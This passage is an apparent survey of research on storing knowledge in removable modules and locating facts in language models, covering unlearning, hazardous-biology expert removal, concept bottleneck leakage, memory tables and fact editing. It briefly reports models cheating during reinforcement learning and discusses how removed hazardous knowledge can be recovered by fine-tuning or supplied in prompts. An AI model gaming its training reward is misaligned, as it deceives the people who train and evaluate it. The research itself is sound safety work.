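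Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sources and called the resulting models NULLs. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia for seven passes and treated each of the roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared feed-forward neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. A random number generator seeded with the article's title chose which 100 of the 8,000 would run, so the same title always selected the same neurons. On average, two articles share only one or two of their 100 sink neurons.

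To remove an article, the team ran the model with the sink of the most similar other article instead. They tested what the model still knew with fill-in-the-blank questions, using the ratio

R = P(correct answer) / average P(plausible wrong answers),

adjusted for the length of the answers. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They also trained a comparison model without the articles in question, which allowed them to divide the facts into three groups:

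- *Unique facts* appear in only one article, and the comparison model gets them wrong. With the article's sink off, R dropped sharply.
- *Inferred facts* also appear in only one article, but the comparison model still gets them right, presumably by working them out from related text. R stayed above 1 with the sink off.
- *Shared facts* appear in several articles. R hardly changed.

The model with the sink off came close to the comparison model in all three groups. Two methods that fine-tune a finished model to forget did much worse, damaging facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target.

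The team then tried to recover removed text. They trained another 1-billion-parameter model on web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, with one sink for the books. With that sink turned off, the model was no easier to retrain on the books than one that had never seen them, and automatically generated prompts designed to extract the text worked no better on it. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, within 10 steps.

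This is strong evidence at an unusually fine level of detail, but switching off a sink doesn't delete it. Anyone with the weights and the random number generator could switch an article's sink back on by supplying its title. To delete the article permanently, a developer would have to erase its sink neurons, each of which also belongs to the sinks of about 75,000 other articles. Deleting one article this way would barely affect the others, but deleting thousands might affect them noticeably. Ghosal and colleagues describe permanent deletion, but their main tests only switch sinks off.

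Sorting facts by the number of sources is also wrong for some purposes. It suits copyright, because a publisher can object to the use of its article but not to a fact that every newspaper reported. But if a customer's address appears in several documents and each document is a separate source, the address counts as shared information and is likely to stay in the shared neurons. The shop would have to group all the documents about one customer into a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match the original sources.

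### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch, so a company can't use them on a model it already has. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of three finished models. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Their method, REX, has four steps.

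1. In each layer, find the eight experts that text about hazardous biology uses most, compared with general text. Add copies of them to the model and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and runs without the new ones. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
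3. Remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what remains.
4. Put the new experts back for any later fine-tuning, then remove them again before release.

The team measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. These are the scores for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
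| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% |
| The same model with the experts put back | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts, which are then removed | 42.8% |
| RMU alone, before and after fine-tuning | 44.1%, then 78.3% |

Removing the experts left about 65% of the original above-chance score. Much of the knowledge therefore remained elsewhere, including in parts that step 2 never trains, such as the attention heads. This separation is much weaker than that of methods that start from scratch, which shows how hard it is to clear knowledge out of weights that already have it. The low score of 32.4% depends on RMU. The removed experts do hold a working copy of the knowledge, since putting them back restores nearly the whole score.

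Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which is a good result for a developer who does all the fine-tuning before releasing the model. Someone who downloads the public version has no removable experts to attach, so the 63.0% is a better guide to what that person would get. It is still well below the 78.3% for RMU alone. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science text, so this was ordinary use of the model. A deliberate attempt to recover the biology would probably get more of it back.

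### Overlapping subjects and supplied information

Removing the experts in REX also removed some harmless biology knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions on a broad academic test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost points. Drug designers and weapon-makers need much of the same knowledge, and no choice of masks can remove it for only one of them. Anthropic, which supported the research on GRAM, acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

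But training can reduce the overlap. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. The more masking they used, the more the models' activations for biology differed from those for other subjects. The researchers left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods. When the models forgot the same amount of biology, the most separated ones had about a quarter of the damage to other subjects under two of the methods, and somewhat less damage under the third. Masking may have changed the models in other ways, but the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six.

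In those models, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also moved away from the remaining subjects, although the masks had treated them all alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, because articles on those three subjects contain unlabelled biology. If they are right, the process that draws knowledge from an unlabelled virology paper into the module may also draw in useful medical knowledge, which the public version would then lose.

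Removing a module also can't stop a model from inferring the missing information from its remaining knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, the inferred facts remained even when the team trained a model without the article. Filtering therefore has the same limit, so even a module that matched it perfectly would leave whatever a capable model can deduce. That amount will presumably grow as models get better at reasoning.

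A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. Modules control only the knowledge stored in a model's weights, and the shared weights keep the general ability to read and apply a text. Shilov and colleagues expect their masked models to be vulnerable to this, because filtered models are, and they recommend masking as one safeguard among several. A public chatbot with its virology module turned off but web search turned on could look up much of the information the module would have provided.

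### Frontier models and later training

Models trained from scratch with these methods had at most 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any version of Claude. Nearly all the evidence also consists of losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. A model that predicts virology papers badly will probably be bad at virology, but nobody has asked one of these models to plan an experiment, and the small ones couldn't have done so even with their modules on. Only REX used larger models and tested them with questions, but the questions were multiple-choice, which aren't practical tasks either.

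Commercial models also go through a long stage of post-training, which could undo the separation. If a developer fine-tunes the whole model on helpful answers about medicine, the shared weights may learn some of what the module held. They may also come to depend on the module again, since the fine-tuning doesn't train them with the module removed. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether post-training would reinforce the separation or weaken it, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs.

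*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best sign that routing can work during post-training, though it targeted cheating rather than knowledge. The researchers routed examples of cheating into removable weights in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Removing those weights reduced or eliminated the cheating, and the models kept most of what they had learned about the intended task. But the researchers added new weights to finished models for a behaviour that appeared during post-training, so a module that already holds virology knowledge from pretraining still needs its own test.

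## Do modules hold what they are named for when nothing forces them to?

A virology module built with gradient masks holds virology knowledge largely because the masks stop other weights from learning it. Many other designs only set aside a place for information and label it, for example "wing colour", "expert" or "memory". The model can still use it for something else or bypass it.

### Named concepts that carry more than their names

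A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. A concept network scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as red wings or bone spurs, and a label network then predicts the answer from those scores alone. This design, which Koh and colleagues studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), lets a doctor see which concepts led to a diagnosis and correct any that were scored wrongly.

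There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the label network learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept network. In joint training, both networks learn together by minimising

L = L_label + λ · L_concept,

where λ sets how much mistakes about the concepts count.

The scores are usually probabilities, which leaves room for extra information in the decimals. Suppose a bird belongs to a certain species if it has red wings or a red tail, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept network might give these scores:

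| Red wings | Red tail | Belongs to the species | Score for "red wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

When rounded, these scores always give the correct wing colour. But a label network that reads only this score, with a threshold of 0.25, also always identifies the species correctly, while the true wing colour would do so in only three cases out of four. The network does better because the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 encodes the tail colour.

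This becomes a problem when an expert corrects the model. If the expert sees that a red-tailed bird doesn't have red wings and sets the score for red wings to 0, the label network switches from the right species to the wrong one.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found such a leak in models that grade arthritis from X-rays. They kept only one of ten medical concepts in the bottleneck at a time. A classifier given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than their 0.42 with all ten concepts. The researchers concluded that "there is no concept bottleneck". Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true concepts, which suggested a reason to keep the label out of the concept network's training.

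Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training doesn't always keep other information out of concept scores. They trained a model to score handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A label network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. If the scores had held only the answers to those questions, it would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also contains information about which other digit the image shows.

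The team also tried giving the missing information its own place. In a task that depended on three concepts, they named two and added an unlabelled slot for the third. The slot didn't reliably capture the third concept, and the scores for the two named concepts still leaked information. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

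### Measuring the leak and closing it

Accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models that were right about essentially every concept and every label. When the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts, one model did as well as a label network trained on true concepts. The other did 67 percentage points worse. They measure the leak in a single concept as

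max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ its score and y the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In the bird example, the uncertainty about the species is 0.81 bits. The true wing colour removes 0.31 bits of it and the score removes all 0.81, so the leak is 0.62. Across eight datasets, the average of this measure over all concepts had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when given the true concepts. Raising λ reduced the leak but never to zero.

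*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts only information about the label that the true concepts don't provide together. By that definition the bird example has no leak, because wings and tail together determine the species. The stricter definition is useful for checking whether the list of concepts accounts for the answer, but correcting one concept safely requires the measure from Parisini's team.

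Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to close the leak by penalising any part of a score that its own concept doesn't predict. On one set of object images, the scores of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a feature that wasn't on the list of concepts. The strongest penalty cut this to zero, but accuracy at naming the object's shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The listed concepts carry little information about shape, so most of the original accuracy must have come from the leak. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, the same penalty only reduced the figure from 18.5% to 17.6%.

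The ordinary models also kept information that was useless for predicting the label. This information seems to have stayed only because nothing in training removed it, and even the weakest penalty eliminated it. The pressure view explains why a model stores what lowers its loss, but not why it keeps information that doesn't help.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers shouldn't aim for zero leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model without leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed activations was right 73.3% of the time and recognised the concepts almost as well.

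Such models often ignore an expert's corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a loss term that penalizes mistakes the model makes when given the true concepts. Corrections then improved the model's accuracy. For each species, about four of the five largest weights were also on the same concepts as in the model without leakage.

This is a good argument for tolerating leaks when the goal is to correct a model, since correction only requires the model to use the named concepts. It is weaker when the goal is to inspect the model, because two birds with identical concept scores could still get different labels, and a reader of the scores couldn't tell why.

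### Balanced experts may not be specialists

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router learns which experts to use from the same loss as the rest of the network. That loss doesn't require each expert to specialize in a subject such as law or biology, even though the word "expert" suggests it. The router might sort tokens by subject, by their role in the sentence, or in no useful way at all.

Developers often add a load-balancing loss so that every expert processes a similar share of the text, but this doesn't make the experts specialize. If a model with two experts trains on equal amounts of biology and law, each expert processes half the text whether it receives all of one subject or half of each.

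In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how specialised experts became when trained on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. They used gradient sizes to calculate how much of each expert's training signal came from its main task. Load-balancing losses spread the work more evenly across experts but barely changed this share. The team then rewarded the router for grouping examples whose gradients pointed in similar directions. The experts became more specialised, and accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher than with the task loss alone.

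Such a small gain suggests that ordinary training only weakly rewards specialising, at least on these tasks. The experts were small sets of weights added to existing models, so the result may not apply to a large model trained with experts from the start. The comparison was also between tasks, so it doesn't show whether experts in large language models specialise by subject or by syntax.

The earlier attempt to move hazardous biology into removable experts gives some indirect evidence about whether experts hold particular subjects. The router sent biology text to certain experts more often than to others, but much of the model's knowledge of biology lay elsewhere. How often an expert receives text on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much of that subject it holds.

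### What a learned memory takes with it

Some designers add a block of weights to a model to store information. Its contents can't be read directly, so the main way to find out what it holds is to switch it off and see what changes.

The easiest case is *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its module is trained to imitate the predictions of a kNN-LM store, compressing the patterns in about 5 billion tokens of text into 1 billion parameters. The system mixes the module's predictions with those of a separately trained language model. As with the store, switching the module off leaves the original language model intact, including any facts that both it and the module learned. On WebQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 37.45% with the module and 29.28% without it.

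Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built a memory into the network from the start of pretraining. Their module, Engram, comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and works like this:

1. At each position in the text, the software takes the last two and the last three tokens. If each word were one token, these might be "ceramic mug" and "blue ceramic mug".
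2. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each phrase into row numbers in a very large table. Each row is a vector that training adjusts like any other weights.
3. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the current activations and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. If the phrase doesn't fit its context, the gate can nearly close.
4. The network adds the result to the token's activation vector and continues.

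Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original values, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. Scores on reading-comprehension tests, where the answer is in the supplied text, stayed at 81% to 93% of their original values. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

The drop shows that the model needs the table, but the table may not hold most of the facts. The model had never run without it, so some of the loss may come from the disruption of removing it, as the team acknowledges. Their other experiments also suggest that the table helps the model recognise names. An ordinary model needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a person and not a country. With Engram, activations at layer 5 resembled those at about layer 12 of a model without it.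 If later layers have come to depend on names already being recognised, removing the table could prevent the model from retrieving facts still stored in those layers.

The Engram model scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, while an ordinary model of the same size, with more experts instead of a table, scored 48.8%. The table therefore made little difference to the whole system's factual knowledge, even though the system came to depend on it. This comparison doesn't settle the question. Briefly retraining the Engram model with the table off, as in the recovery tests on removable modules, would be more informative.

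A model can depend on a memory module without storing much in it. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that an image generator needed its Engram module to work properly. But another generator, trained from scratch with fixed random numbers in the module's table, produced images that were almost as good. A standard error measure rose by only 0.10, and a second quality measure improved from 259 to 285. The generator used the extra pathway but relied little on the table's contents. Running the same control in a language model would help show whether Engram's table holds facts there.

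A model can also learn to do without its memory. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models, Praxis and Logos, each with a hashed phrase table similar to Engram's. In both, training closed the gates. Deleting the table from Logos removed 1.77 billion parameters, about 15% of the model, but changed its loss on unseen text by less than 0.001. The table may have been redundant because the early layers already combined neighbouring tokens. Vollmer also found that the training software had never used the intended optimiser, the method that turns gradients into updates, so a correctly trained model might have kept using the table.

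*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) found that switching the table on or off made little difference when it stored single tokens instead of phrases. Redundancy would also explain this result, since every language model already has a vector for each token.

These differences matter more as the design spreads. According to *NGM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combines hashed phrases with a gate.

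Memory layers are a related design that puts large tables of keys and values inside the network. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found that the gates in one model with learned memory banks opened during training, averaging 0.42 for banks belonging to single layers and 0.30 for a bank that all layers shared. An open gate is evidence that the model uses a memory's output, but not that the memory stores facts, as the image generator shows. Gate values also can't show what would remain if someone removed the banks.

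### Separate paths for thinking and answering

Some language models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and the user chooses the mode with a short command. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer, and patterns from one mode turn up in the other. A model told to answer directly may still write thousands of tokens and interrupt the answer with words such as "wait" and "hmm".

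Training alone has only partly fixed this. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the best earlier training recipe to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's direct answers were less than half as long as its reasoned ones but had nearly as many self-interruptions, 6.01 per answer compared with 6.91.

Their own design gives every layer two feed-forward blocks, one for each mode. The user's command selects one block for the whole answer, and the unused block receives no gradient. Attention and the other components remain shared. Trained on the same data, the two versions gave these direct answers:

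| Qwen3-4B, direct answers to competition mathematics | Training alone | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interruptions per answer | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| Average length in tokens | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| Correct answers | 35.33% | 44.67% |

Accuracy in the reasoning mode differed by less than 1.5 points between the two versions, so the separation cost little.

Counting words like "wait" makes the separation look cleaner than it is. An answer of 4,101 tokens is hardly direct, and the model may still be working through the problem without writing those words. The released version of Qwen3-4B averages only 0.17 self-interruptions per direct answer, but those answers average 12,506 tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, separate blocks eliminated the self-interruptions on a set of hard science questions, but direct answers grew from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens and were no more accurate.

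The two blocks also start as copies of the same trained weights, and the shared attention layers learn from both modes. The block for direct answers may therefore still be able to reason at length, even if it has been trained not to.

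## Does a fact have a single location inside a network?

An ordinary language model has no part reserved for facts. If it has learned a mug's price, an owner who wants to erase the price would want to know which weights to change. Researchers have looked for individual facts by reading them from a network's parts, by changing activations to see which ones affect the answer, and by changing weights to see where they can write a new answer. As the testing view predicts, these methods can give different locations for the same fact.

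### Feed-forward blocks as lookup tables

The case for a single location starts with the feed-forward blocks. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues proposed that each block works like a lookup table. In simplified form, its output is

m(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ,

where x is the vector for one token and the sum runs over the block's neurons. Training gives each neuron a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the token matches the key, and f turns that match into the neuron's activation. The block then adds the value to the token's vector in proportion to the activation. For example, a neuron whose key matches "Space Needle" might have a value that raises the score of "Seattle". Geva and colleagues found that keys matched recognisable patterns in text and that values favoured particular next words.

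If facts are stored this way, a few neurons might hold each one. Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for such neurons in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They raised a neuron's activation from zero to its usual value in small steps and added up how much each step increased the probability of the right answer. They called the neurons with the highest totals "knowledge neurons" and found that suppressing or amplifying them changed the model's predictions.

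Later tests weakened this result. Niu and colleagues used the same method to look for grammatical patterns and found neurons for those too. Changing the neurons tended to shift probabilities without changing the model's top answer. The method can also identify different neurons for different wordings of the same fact, so editing the neurons found with one wording may not delete the fact for the others.

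### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to look for the activations that carry a fact towards the answer. The example below applies it to the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", with probabilities from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

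1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run it a third time with the same noise, but replace the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. Then let the model continue.
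4. Repeat the third step for every token and layer, and record how much of the lost probability comes back each time.

If restoring one layer's activations raised the probability to 0.463, for instance, it would have recovered about half of the loss.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements through GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the middle of the network, restoring the original activations helped most at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, where it recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring early activations no longer helped when the team held the later feed-forward outputs in their noisy state, so the early activations had apparently been helping by giving those later blocks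 the right input.

These results support the earlier account of Poland and Warsaw, in which feed-forward blocks supply a subject's properties and later attention heads pass on the relevant one. The team placed the first step in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name.

Activations are temporary, so tracing can't show directly which weights store the fact. Restoring even the most effective activation recovered less than half of the average loss.

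### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

To test the idea on weights, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact in one feed-forward block. It treats the block's second weight matrix W as a table that turns keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the software finds the key k that the block produces for "Space Needle" and a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". Leaving out a correction that protects other facts, the new matrix is

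W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the block now returns the new value for this key. A key at right angles to k gets the same value as before. On one standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after such an edit.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that people usually edit. At layer 6, the standard choice, edits were slightly less successful when tracing pointed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of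 layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing has little left to predict when edits succeed nearly everywhere. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and harder tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject. The choice of layer then explained less, averaging 58.5% across all combinations of method and task, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was no real help with erasing facts, the task that matters most to an owner who wants to delete a price.

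The main reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that tracing finds where the model carries a fact while it computes the answer, whereas an edit can work anywhere it can add a strong enough signal for a different answer. The layers' contributions to a word's score add up, so editing a single layer can raise the score for "Paris" enough to outweigh what the other layers add for "Seattle".

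This reply seems right, and it saves part of the original hypothesis. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal what feed-forward blocks do in recall. What their experiment undermines is the practice of using tracing to choose a layer to edit, and of treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored there. (Nobody knew in advance where GPT-J kept these facts, so the team had no known location against which to check either method.)

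If an edit works by outweighing the old answer, the weights that produced "Seattle" may still be there, so the edit may not delete the old fact. A shop that edits its assistant to quote 21 dollars instead of 18 may not have removed the old price from the model.

### Backup routes to the same answer

Tracing restores one place at a time, so it can't easily show whether a fact needs several layers or has more than one route to the output. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied both questions in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

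They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model could stop processing Merkel's name. They copied the name's vector from a layer into all later ones and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer where this worked was, on average, about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

Next they tested which of those early layers the model needed. They passed Merkel's vector through only some of the layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers. The sets of layers it needed had an average of 5.9 members in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as one member. At least one layer was skipped in 78.6% of Qwen's sets, compared with 33.1% of Llama's.

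Extending the search into later layers revealed a second route that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative routes were longer and ended much deeper in the network, around layers 14 and 18. In about a third of cases, the start of one route could be joined to the end of the other.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are stored across many layers and that the usual view, that particular feed-forward layers store them, is misleading. Their experiment is better evidence about processing than about storage. A layer may be necessary for producing Angela Merkel's mother tongue without containing any information about it, because the layer identifies who she is or puts the answer into a form that later layers can use. They also don't know whether a model ever uses the second route when nobody interferes with the first.

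Even so, the backup routes matter for anyone who tries to delete a fact by disabling the layers that seem to retrieve it, because the model might use a backup only once those layers are disabled.

### Where newly learned facts go

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, asked where a model stores facts learned in fine-tuning. They taught four models the casts of invented films, using just under 10,000 short articles and questions. They then ran the original model and switched to the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens, because ordinary patching replaces a whole activation vector, including everything that earlier layers contributed to it.

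Test prompts named an actor and asked for a co-star. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them at all other positions recovered almost none. Sometimes one of the two positions was enough. With the new weights on the last token alone, Gemma ranked the right word in its top five 53% of the time, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. With the new weights on the actor's name alone, GPT-2 XL did so 28% of the time.

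Nief and colleagues found that a model can retrieve the same new fact either when it reads a name or just before it answers. Because a Transformer applies the same weights at every token, this result shows when the model uses the fact but not which weights hold it. In further tests, they swapped individual components and found that retrieval just before the answer involved both attention and feed-forward blocks in the final layers.

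A network may also store what a person considers one fact as two separate facts. Nief and colleagues draw on earlier findings that a model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" fails to learn the sentence with the names reversed. If the training data contains both directions, a model may learn each separately, and a test in one direction would miss a copy that survives in the other.

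Locations can also move during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. The number of attention heads that helped only with particular answers rose from 11 to 99, but few heads kept that role. The overlap between the sets of these heads in the last snapshot and the finished model was only 0.2 (the heads in both sets divided by the heads in either). That low figure is less striking given how much training separated the two, since the snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and training continued to about 2.7 trillion. The feed-forward blocks were more stable. Still, a shop that located a price in its assistant would need to look again after further training.

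### Separating memorisation from reasoning

Memorisation in general may be easier to locate than a single fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to locate it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Loss curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights at once.

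For one memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, since a small change along them spoils the recitation. But each passage depends on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage and zero for 9,999 others, while a direction used for grammar has a curvature of 5 for all of them. Averaged over the 10,000 passages, the first direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the second has 5. The directions used for memorising therefore look flat on average, and researchers can find them without knowing which passages the model has memorised.

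The team estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens and sorted components of the feed-forward weights in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by curvature. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These differences are a matter of degree, so the two kinds of component overlap in what they do.

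After the flattest components were removed, the model recited much less memorised text, including passages the team hadn't targeted. It also became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. It could still answer factual questions from a supplied text, and its logical reasoning held up and sometimes improved.

For the shop, this would be a crude way to make an assistant rely on its database. The assistant would probably lose many memorised prices and still be able to read a row, but it might add up the order wrongly. The method also wouldn't help to find where the network stores the price of one mug. Merullo and colleagues think individual memories are hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

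### Neurons with readable jobs

Interest in single neurons revived in late 2026. Many researchers had given up on them because one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers then trained separate models to separate those concepts.

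In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the famous examples of superposition were misread. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

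The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, as Cammarata acknowledges. Other researchers doubt the wider conclusion. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

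A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence. In a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen model, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than distinguishing between passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several meanings.

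Their figure for weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if every neuron is readable, explaining a large model's answer may mean reading many more of them.

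### Why a readable neuron doesn't hold a whole fact

Even if each neuron has one meaning, each fact is unlikely to have its own neuron, because there are too many facts. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, while the Wikipedia database built for the limited memory language models has 54.6 million rows. If the model stored all those facts, it would have about 119 of them for every neuron.

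The strongest evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), an Anthropic study of both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

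One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the model identifies the author of the fourth Gospel and when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron doesn't hold either fact. Something else in the network has to connect the Gospel or the program with that name.

Suppose a model scores "Seattle" 3 points above "Portland" as the location of the Space Needle, and twenty neurons each add half a point to that lead. One might respond to landmarks in Washington State, another to observation towers and a third to names of cities in the north-west. Although each has a clear function, switching off any one of them still leaves "Seattle" 2.5 points ahead. A researcher would have to switch off seven to change the answer, and several different groups of seven would work. Each of those neurons also helps with other facts, which the model might then get wrong.

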